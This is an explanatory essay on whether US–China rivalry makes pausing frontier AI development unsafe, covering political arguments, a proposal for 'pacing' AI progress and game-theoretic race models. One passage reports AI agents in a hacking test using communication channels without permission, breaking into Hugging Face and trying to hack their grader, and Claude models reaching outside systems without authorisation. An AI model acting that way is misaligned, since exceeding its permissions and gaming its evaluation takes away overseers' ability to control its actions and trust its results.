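# AI patents, research talent and whether national rivalry makes a pause in AI development unsafe

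## The argument that a rival makes pausing unsafe

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems at a given time. Both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength, and since about 2017 American politicians, executives and commentators have described the two countries as being in a race. Many of them conclude that the United States cannot regulate advanced AI strictly, let alone pause its development, because China would overtake it.

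People often cite patent counts as evidence that the contest between the US and China is close, since Chinese applicants file for more AI patents than American ones do. They also often cite American research's reliance on doctoral students born abroad. Whether rivalry makes a pause unsafe matters because many researchers, and lately the heads of the largest AI companies, think AI is developing faster than anyone's ability to keep it safe. If the argument is right, a pause, the most obvious remedy, would be worse than the danger it is meant to address.

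80,000 Hours' podcast script *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a fair short version of the argument, which its presenter then disputes. The argument is that the US can't safely slow down because China won't, and that if only one of them slows down, an authoritarian government could end up building the most powerful technology in history. In full, the argument has five premises.

1. The rivalry is a race: arriving first brings a prize that arriving second does not, so each side gains by hurrying.
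2. Regulating or pausing AI slows a country relative to its rival.
3. The rival is close enough to overtake, as its patents and its researchers are said to show.
4. Being overtaken is more dangerous than going on.
5. No mutual pause, in which the rivals stop together, is available.

Therefore a pause is unsafe.

None of the five premises is silly, and most people who use the argument state only one or two of them. The first three together imply that a country that pauses will lose something valuable. Premise 4 is that this loss would be worse than whatever the pause was meant to prevent. Premise 5 extends the objection from a pause by one country to any pause.

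Premise 2 assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges this assumption, arguing that Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and would lose some of that help if American progress slowed.

Premise 3, that a rival is close enough to overtake the leader during a pause, doesn't specify how long the pause would last. A lead that would disappear during a two-year pause might survive a two-month one. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Donald Trump's former AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks people rely instead on other signs of Chinese strength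 and mistake resources for capabilities. Patents and doctoral graduates are resources in that sense, so whether they measure the gap at the frontier at all needs checking.

### Pause, slowdown, regulation

In a pause, developers stop building AI systems more capable than existing ones, either for a limited time or until some condition is met. People could go on using ChatGPT or Claude as they do today, and businesses could go on finding new uses for them (80,000 Hours, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, 2026). In a slowdown, developers keep building more capable systems but deliberately do so at a reduced pace. Ordinary regulation covers all milder measures, such as safety tests before release, incident reports, audits and liability for harm.

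The argument applies to these proposals very unequally, and it can be strong against a pause but weak against a reporting requirement. Suppose the rival carries on at full speed, as premise 2 assumes. A country that works at a fraction *s* of its former speed for *t* months gives up (1 − *s*) × *t* months of its lead. A full pause has *s* = 0, so a country that pauses for a year gives up twelve months, while one that works at three-quarters speed for a year gives up three. A rule that makes a company test a finished model before selling it may reduce the lead very little, because the company can train the next model in the meantime. Someone who believes the US is six months ahead could therefore reject the pause, accept the slowdown and hardly worry about the testing rule, all on the same premises. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that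 the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, though the exact figure is too rough to rely on.

A second distinction is between a unilateral pause, which one country makes whatever its rivals do, and a mutual one. Most people who want a pause want the mutual kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a treaty with China and an opponent keeps replying that America mustn't stop alone. The piece also gives real examples. The activist group Pause AI asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is not for one country to cease research and fall behind. David Krueger, who gave the keynote at a round of pause protests, proposes that company leaders first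 agree to a conditional pause, then the US and China, then everyone else. Premises 1 to 4 are irrelevant to these proposals. Only premise 5 applies to them, and it is the one the opponent in the dialogue argues for least, though real opponents may argue for it better.

### What "unsafe" means

The conclusion that a pause is unsafe is also ambiguous, because it could refer to three different dangers. A hostile rival might gain power. A less careful developer might build powerful AI first and cause an accident that a careful one would have avoided. Or people might lose control of a powerful AI system, meaning they could no longer correct or stop it, whoever built it.

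Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, combined the first two in a September 2026 essay. Amodei wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they escaped those risks they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Stefan Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage and objects that Amodei elsewhere warns of AI escaping human control, yet treats Chinese AI as a tool that obeys the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, because the passage covers both possibilities. Bauschard more convincingly asks how a lead on a model benchmark becomes military domination, when drones also need factories, minerals, engineers and supply chains.

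Whether a pause is unsafe depends on which sense of the word is meant. If the fear is a hostile rival, pausing alone looks unsafe, provided that powerful AI stays under the command of whoever builds it. If the fear is a careless developer, the case against pausing depends on American companies being more careful than Chinese ones, and hurrying is likely to make them less careful. If the fear is loss of control, a pause is one of the remedies. A politician who calls a pause unsafe in the first sense therefore doesn't contradict an engineer who calls the lack of one unsafe in the last. Premise 4 requires weighing these two dangers against each other.

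### From Facebook to Davos

The argument was first used against ordinary regulation, when nobody was proposing a pause. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate in 2018, after Facebook's Cambridge Analytica data scandal, that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

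In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Speakers at a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing that April responded to the proposal, Fox News reported. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, thought a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to negotiate, which is premise 5. Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir warned against "ceding our nascent advantage" and noted that China already required its generative models to display socialist characteristics. He saw a danger that such AI might become the world's standard. Josh Lospinoso of the security company Shift5 expected adversaries to continue developing AI.

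At the same hearing, Matheny recommended licences for new models, limits on open models that people might misuse, and tight export restrictions. The senators, too, preferred regulation to a pause. So the best-known early use of the argument against a pause came from people who thought it still allowed plenty of regulation.

Some technology investors and executives have also appealed to national rivalry. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the "AI war". According to Transformer, such language served companies seeking government contracts and looser rules. It no doubt did for some of them, which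 is a reason to check the argument's premises but not evidence that they are false.

Amodei also made a version of this argument, eight months before he asked for a slowdown. At Davos in January 2026, he said the industry couldn't slow down because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said on the same panel that a slower pace would be better for society but would take coordination.

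### The September 2026 proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Dario Amodei (2026) described two developments that changed his mind, neither related to China. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second development was an accident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

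OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents could hack, with fewer safeguards than it applies to released products because it wanted to find the agents' maximum ability. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that the agents used communication channels without permission, got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over much of the internet. Anthropic had found three cases in which its own Claude models reached outside systems without authorisation.

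Amodei thought the 2023 proposal "made little sense" because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and could hardly deceive anyone, so there was nothing useful to do with the extra time. Amodei compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do show what can go wrong, and Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two studying and correcting them would greatly reduce the risk.

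The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside inspectors, such as the testing nonprofit METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever others did.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some of this difficult, so governments would have to help.
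- **Global coordination.** The US and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify them.

Amodei calls this slowdown "pacing" and says it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Only the first step is unilateral, and it is an inspection rule that need not slow anything. Louis Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, rightly calls the unilateral measures modest.

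On China, Amodei is close to the people who oppose any slowdown. Pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold. If they slow down by more than that, Chinese projects that are not pacing themselves will pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants the lead "as large as possible". Sweta Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) lists the means: restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, stopping smuggling and remote access to data centres, and guarding against the theft of models. Amodei expects these measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years. The third step is a series of possible agreements with China, from bans on particular dangerous uses, through shared testing and a global standards body, to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and finally a general limit on the rate of AI development. Amodei thinks the general limit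 is by far the hardest to get, because the reward for cheating would be so large.

Amodei's position is awkward for anyone who thinks the five premises settle the matter. Amodei agrees that there is a race, that slowing down loses ground, and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger (the first half of premise 4), but not that continuing at full speed is the lesser danger (the second half). On this view, democracies should use some of the time their lead gives them to work on safety. Whether the lead is long enough for that to be useful is a question of fact. But getting from "we must not be overtaken" to "we must not slow down" requires a further premise, that there is no lead to spare.

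*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, identifies a tension in asking the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both are possible in principle, because the lead also depends on China's speed, which chip controls are meant to reduce. The diplomacy is harder, because a US government that is trying to hold China back would be an awkward partner for the third step.

### The American reactions

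Amodei's main competitors agreed with his essay within about two days. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an earlier proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models before release.

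Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks that the companies calling for restraint face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting though all would do better by cooperating. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. In 2025 OpenAI had written into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, which is the argument about national rivalry applied to companies. Yet OpenAI also interrupted its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Competition makes restraint difficult, but evidently a company can still hold back, at least for a few weeks.

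President Trump responded on September 14 in a series of Truth Social posts, which The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026) reproduces. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that China's president, Xi Jinping, would do nothing to stand in the way of AI.

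This is a purer form of the argument than the one senators heard in 2023. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is the strongest version of premise 1, in which the winner gets everything. Calling loss of control a hoax removes one of the two dangers weighed in premise 4, leaving only the danger of being overtaken. The remark about Xi stands in for premise 5. But Trump dropped premise 3. He wrote that the US was leading every other country "by a lot" and that nobody should kill the golden goose. Sacks had argued that America couldn't slow down because its lead was so short, whereas Trump treated a long lead as something to protect. If both a short lead and a long one count against slowing down, then the argument doesn't depend on the size of the lead, or on the patents and graduates that people cite to estimate it.

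Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter". Amodei cites Bessent approvingly on this danger, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* observes that Trump and Amodei agree on keeping China behind. The dispute inside the United States is over what to do with the lead while the country holds it.

Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues against the plan more carefully than the title suggests. Leavy sees two ways to win. One is to be first to reach superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all intellectual work. The other is to own the open-weight model, one that anybody can download and modify, on which the rest of the world builds. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, and that China already leads in open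 models, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Leavy has identified a real drawback, since inspectors and recall powers are poorly suited to a model that nobody can take back once it is released. But this is a drawback of regulation, and it would arise even if capabilities advanced as fast as ever. Competition for downloads is also a race only in a loose sense, because Qwen's popularity does not stop an American company from releasing a better open model next month.

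Other American critics did not object to slowing down. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom but asked why the company winning that race should set its speed. Critics questioned motives on both sides. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* pointed out that Trump had spent millions of dollars on shares in technology companies pursuing AI.

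In a post at the end of November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. It also contains Amodei's plainest statement on stopping altogether, that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can, in Amodei's view, build it safely.

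In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and asked Amodei to say whether a pause that included every relevant party would be desirable. It is a good question for anyone who uses the argument. Amodei's other two reasons would count against a pause just as much if the United States were the only country with AI.

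## When a rivalry is a race, and when pausing pays

A rivalry is a race if there is a prize for arriving first, and the claim "Whoever wins AI, wins" assumes that AI offers one. The benefit of hurrying is the increase in a country's chance of getting the prize multiplied by the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first to arrive is than the second. If hurrying raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, and winning is worth 8 units more than losing, the benefit is 2 units. A country that expects the downsides of hurrying to total 3 units should therefore take its time.

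A bitter rivalry is therefore not always a race. A rival may copy every advance so quickly that hurrying hardly changes who is ahead, or coming second may be nearly as good as coming first.

### Is there a finish line?

Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, a ChinaTalk article from the time of GPT-4, distinguish definite races from indefinite ones. A definite race, such as a marathon, has a clear finish line and a permanent result, and it doesn't matter who was ahead halfway. An indefinite race has no finish line, each side's position matters at every moment, and either side can make up a loss later. Only a definite race offers a prize for arriving first, so "open-ended competition" is a better name for the indefinite kind.

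Their example of open-ended competition is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its fleet. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than comparable ships and carried far more guns, and both countries hurried to build more like it. Britain gained no lasting advantage from building the first one, because Germany could build dreadnoughts too. A country that paused building would have been weaker until it caught up, which would have been serious mainly if war came before then.

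But the lack of a finish line didn't make restraint easier. When the British official Sir Charles Hardinge asked Kaiser Wilhelm II whether Germany could stop building ships or build fewer, the Kaiser answered that Germany would rather fight, as a matter of "national honour and dignity". ChinaTalk's editor adds that the competitors partly misjudged what they were competing over, since prewar navies invested too little in submarines.

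In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) think AI is like this. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan compares the contest with China to the space race, which had an obvious end in the Moon landing. Arbel and Tokson see no such endpoint in AI, because military capabilities accumulate and rivals copy them. They think a country could make its lead permanent only by using it, for instance by conquering its rival or threatening it into submission, and that officials who mean this by "winning" should say so. They think commercial leads are no more durable, because users switch easily between models. Their best example is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

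Writing in May 2026, Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They also admit that recursive self-improvement is a possible exception within AI, because it could compound a lead. They doubt that such a lead would last, because technologies usually meet diminishing returns and the rival's systems would start improving themselves too. In September, Amodei reported that self-improvement was already speeding up AI, which makes the exception harder to dismiss.

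A race between two countries would have a finish line if the leader could at some point stop the follower from ever catching up. Faster progress alone doesn't create one. If both countries speed up in the same way six months apart, the follower will still reach the leader's current position in six months. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would let the leader stop a rival that has nuclear weapons.

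Prasad and Welch agree that AI has no finish line, yet conclude that the United States must stay ahead. They reason that if position always matters, any period of being behind matters too. If China got economically transformative AI first, the gap between the two economies could grow exponentially, and they note that the larger economies eventually won the Second World War. Even brief parity might tempt China's leaders to act against Taiwan before the chance passed. Nicholas Mulder of Cornell University calls this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia".

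This is a good reason to worry about a long pause, but a weaker reason to worry about a short one that preserves some of the lead. A growing American lead could also push China into a gamble. One of their own examples is Japan, whose leaders attacked the United States in 1941 because they expected to become more dependent on it, and China might likewise take a risk if it expected to fall further behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety frighten the other into matching them. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to win the race might be what causes China to join it.

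### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Even if there is a finish line, a country shouldn't necessarily hurry towards it, because hurrying may cause a disaster. The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choice as a game in which exactly one of two countries will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for outcomes such as loss of control,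 new weapons of mass destruction and great-power war.

Abraham and colleagues do not assign values to the variables. If *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.25 and *c* = 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's first in each cell.

| | Country 2 keeps to the baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to the baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

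This is a prisoner's dilemma. Country 1 does better by accelerating whatever Country 2 does (7 instead of 6, or 5 instead of 3), and the same is true for Country 2. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if neither did. Promises don't help, because each country would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

Now raise the cost of catastrophe from 1 to 4.

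| | Country 2 keeps to the baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to the baseline** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. Each country wants to match the other, whether the other holds back or accelerates. Joint restraint and joint acceleration are both stable, meaning neither country gains by changing its choice alone, but both countries prefer joint restraint.

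In general, accelerating against a restrained rival adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected prize. This gain is 2 in these examples. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c* and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. A country should hold back if its confidence that the rival will do so is greater than the gain divided by *c*. That threshold is 50 percent when *c* is 4 and 20 percent when *c* is 10. When *c* is 1, the threshold is 200 percent, so no amount of trust is enough.

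In this model, a country never gains from restraint if its rival is certain to accelerate, however large *c* is. One accelerating country is enough to expose both to the catastrophe, so restraint leaves the country's risk unchanged and lowers its chance of the prize.

Abraham and colleagues think that which game the two governments are playing depends on what they believe. If both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, evidently does think so, since Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding possible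 pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse, while adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, classify a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma because anything powerful enough to be worth racing for is also dangerous enough to ruin the winner. They accept that states may still race. In one of their examples, the US sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds itself. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US doesn't, which it considers equally bad whether or not China stays in control. The US therefore builds, but it would stop if it put the chance of China going ahead at 5 percent. Its decision depends on its belief about China, which evidence could change.

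Two of the industry's leaders have described much the same preference. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin* that someone at Davos in January asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," Hassabis said, and Amodei added, "I would prefer that." A company in a prisoner's dilemma would rather carry on while its competitors stopped. But it is easy to voice support for a pause, and by November Amodei was calling one undesirable as well as infeasible.

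### What makes racers careless

In these games, a country either neglects safety or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016, lets each team choose how much safety to give up. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which seems to be roughly Bessent's view of a Chinese lead.

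Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds the same small amount of disaster risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams cut safety until the gain and loss balance, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative.

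Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, so that capability and safety have the same range, the chance of disaster is:

| Enmity | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
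| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger, sometimes enormously. Adding teams increases it in every case in the table. But when capability matters more than it does in these cases and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners.

Surprisingly, a race is safest when the teams don't know how capable each of them is. If they do know, the strongest team always wins, and it cuts its safety just enough to make competing pointless for the runner-up, which means cutting more when the runner-up is closer. The worst case is therefore a close contest that both sides know is close. Patent counts that persuade Americans the contest is close might make American companies less careful, whether or not the counts are meaningful.

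### A model in which countries can pause

Nobody in Armstrong and colleagues' model can stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, keep the idea that carelessness buys speed but give each of two countries a choice between pausing and racing to superintelligence. A pausing country has safety *s* = 1. A racing country has *s* = 0.85, meaning that its superintelligence, if it wins, has a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Four other quantities describe the situation:

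- the capability gap *Δ* between the leader and the laggard, which is 0 at parity
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all)
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence *C*, in units where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty *σ*, which controls how reliably the stronger country wins.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*)). A country that races against a pausing rival gets a boost equivalent to 0.15 of extra capability. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C* to both sides. So each country's expected utility is

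P(win) × [*s*<sub>own</sub> − (1 − *s*<sub>own</sub>)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*<sub>rival</sub>(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*<sub>rival</sub>)*C*].

Setting the utility of pausing equal to that of racing gives the value of *C* at which a country switches. Write *q* for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *B* for (1 − *s*)/*σ*, with *s* = 0.85. If the rival is pausing, a country pauses once *C* reaches

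*W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

If the rival is racing, it pauses once *C* reaches

*sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

Each of the two countries has two thresholds, one from each formula, for a total of four. With *σ* = 0.1 and *W* = 1, *B* is 1.5, and the formulas simplify to 5.18*q* − 1 and 19.73*q* − 1. At parity, *q* is one half, so each country's thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. One country's payoffs at three values of *C* show what happens on either side of these thresholds.

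| *C* | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is below 1.6, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 is the world of Trust, where each country pauses only if it expects the other to. The confidence a country needs that its rival will pause falls quickly as *C* rises, from 79 percent at *C* = 2 to 31 percent at *C* = 4. Above 8.9 is Safe Harmony, where each country pauses whatever the other does.

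A lead changes the picture. With a gap of 0.2 the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both make the same choice, and still 62 percent if it pauses while the laggard races. It would pause at any *C* if the laggard did, and it pauses even against a racing laggard once *C* passes about 1.35. The laggard has little to lose by gambling and races until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values lies the world of Subversion, in which the leader pauses alone and the laggard tries to overtake it. Above 3.6 both pause. (The laggard would need a *C* of about 16.4 to pause against a racing leader, but by then the leader has long since stopped racing.)

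So a lead makes an unconditional pause by both sides much easier to reach, at 3.6 instead of 8.9. That fits Amodei's idea of using a lead for safety, but is hard to reconcile with Trump's idea that a long lead is a reason not to slow down.

### How much weight the model can bear

With *W* = 1, zero on the utility scale is what a country gets from losing everything to its rival, and a safe loss can never be worth less than that. Many people would instead put zero at today's situation and give subjection to a rival a negative value. If a safe loss is worth −1, as bad as victory is good, the thresholds at parity rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 4.2 and 18.7.

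The underlying preferences are the same in both versions, because only the ratio *W*/(1 + *C*) matters. Armstrong and colleagues call this ratio enmity. If enmity is above about 0.39, two equal countries race. Between 0.10 and 0.39, they pause only if they trust each other, and below 0.10 they pause even without trust. Someone who thinks defeat by China would be half as bad as a catastrophe, with both measured relative to victory, has an enmity of 0.5 and should therefore expect a race.

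A "pause" in this model is also more like a slow, careful race than a stop, because when both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but without any risk. A country that pauses alone at parity still wins 18 percent of the time, and the Safe Harmony result depends entirely on that chance. If pausing means that a country can't win, then a country that pauses against a racing rival faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe with no chance of victory. By racing, it would face the same risk and win half the time. It should then race however large *C* is, as in the RAND model, and Subversion disappears for the same reason. A trust dilemma remains. If each country values a world without superintelligence at half a victory, joint restraint becomes stable once *C* passes about 2.3.

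The figures also depend heavily on *σ*. In Roussel and colleagues' model somebody always builds superintelligence, so *σ* measures how much luck decides the winner, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Raising *σ* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds at parity from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Nobody has measured *σ*, so the thresholds illustrate the model's logic but can't show which world the United States and China are in. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the model by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that whether the model's conditions hold today is "a separate question".

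Roussel and colleagues offer indirect evidence that governments see *C* as rising, such as the open letters and polls since 2023 and the safety institutes several countries founded. But worry about a catastrophe doesn't show how a government weighs it against defeat. And a president who calls the danger a hoax is treating *C*, or the 15 percent, as close to zero.

### Playing for longer than one move

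Real countries can also watch each other and change course, which the one-shot games rule out. Abraham and colleagues extend their own model to many rounds, with AGI failing to arrive in any given round with probability *p*. Until it does, each country collects ordinary returns from AI. For countries that commit to one pace throughout, joint restraint is stable if

(1 − *p*)/*p* × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*]

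is less than the ordinary return from joint restraint minus the ordinary return from accelerating alone. When *p* is 0.9 the first factor is about 0.11, and when *p* is 0.5 it is 1. A prisoner's dilemma is thus about nine times harder to overcome when AGI seems imminent than when it seems about ten rounds away. And if accelerating alone brings better ordinary returns, as it well might, they don't help at all. Countries that can respond to each other do better, because each can threaten to accelerate for good if the other does.

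*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a rivalry with no finish line. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero to full speed, and each firm's profits depend on how capable its AI is compared with the other's. Safety research advances at its own steady speed. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, can happen only while the more capable firm's AI is ahead of what safety research can handle. The paper is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might apply to the United States and China.

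In the model, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low. Both firms earn more by racing than they would if both kept pace with safety ("pacing"), so there is no dilemma. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a trust dilemma. When the risk is high, pacing is stable and unrestrained racing isn't. Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

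In one of their intermediate examples, a firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety research until its rival catches up. If the rival then does the same, the slowdown leads to lasting safety. If the rival never stops racing, the firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when risk is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races. This never happens in the RAND model, where Abraham and colleagues assume that one careless country is enough to endanger both. Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that the danger comes from the most capable AI in existence, so a leader that slows down reduces it until the follower catches up. If their assumption is closer to the truth, a leader can improve safety by slowing down for as long as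 its lead lasts.

The effect of information about a rival also depends on whether teams can watch and respond to each other over time. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes teams more careless, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. Both can be right, because in a contest with a single move, learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners, while over time, information also lets each side catch the other cheating. If firms can hide new models for long enough before releasing them, pacing at intermediate risk breaks down, because a firm that cheats can build up a large lead before anyone responds.

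Even so, more monitoring isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again, Fudenberg and Koh find that very slow detection can leave both firms racing until disaster strikes, but somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. If the firms trust each other's rationality too little, they race to disaster in every equilibrium.

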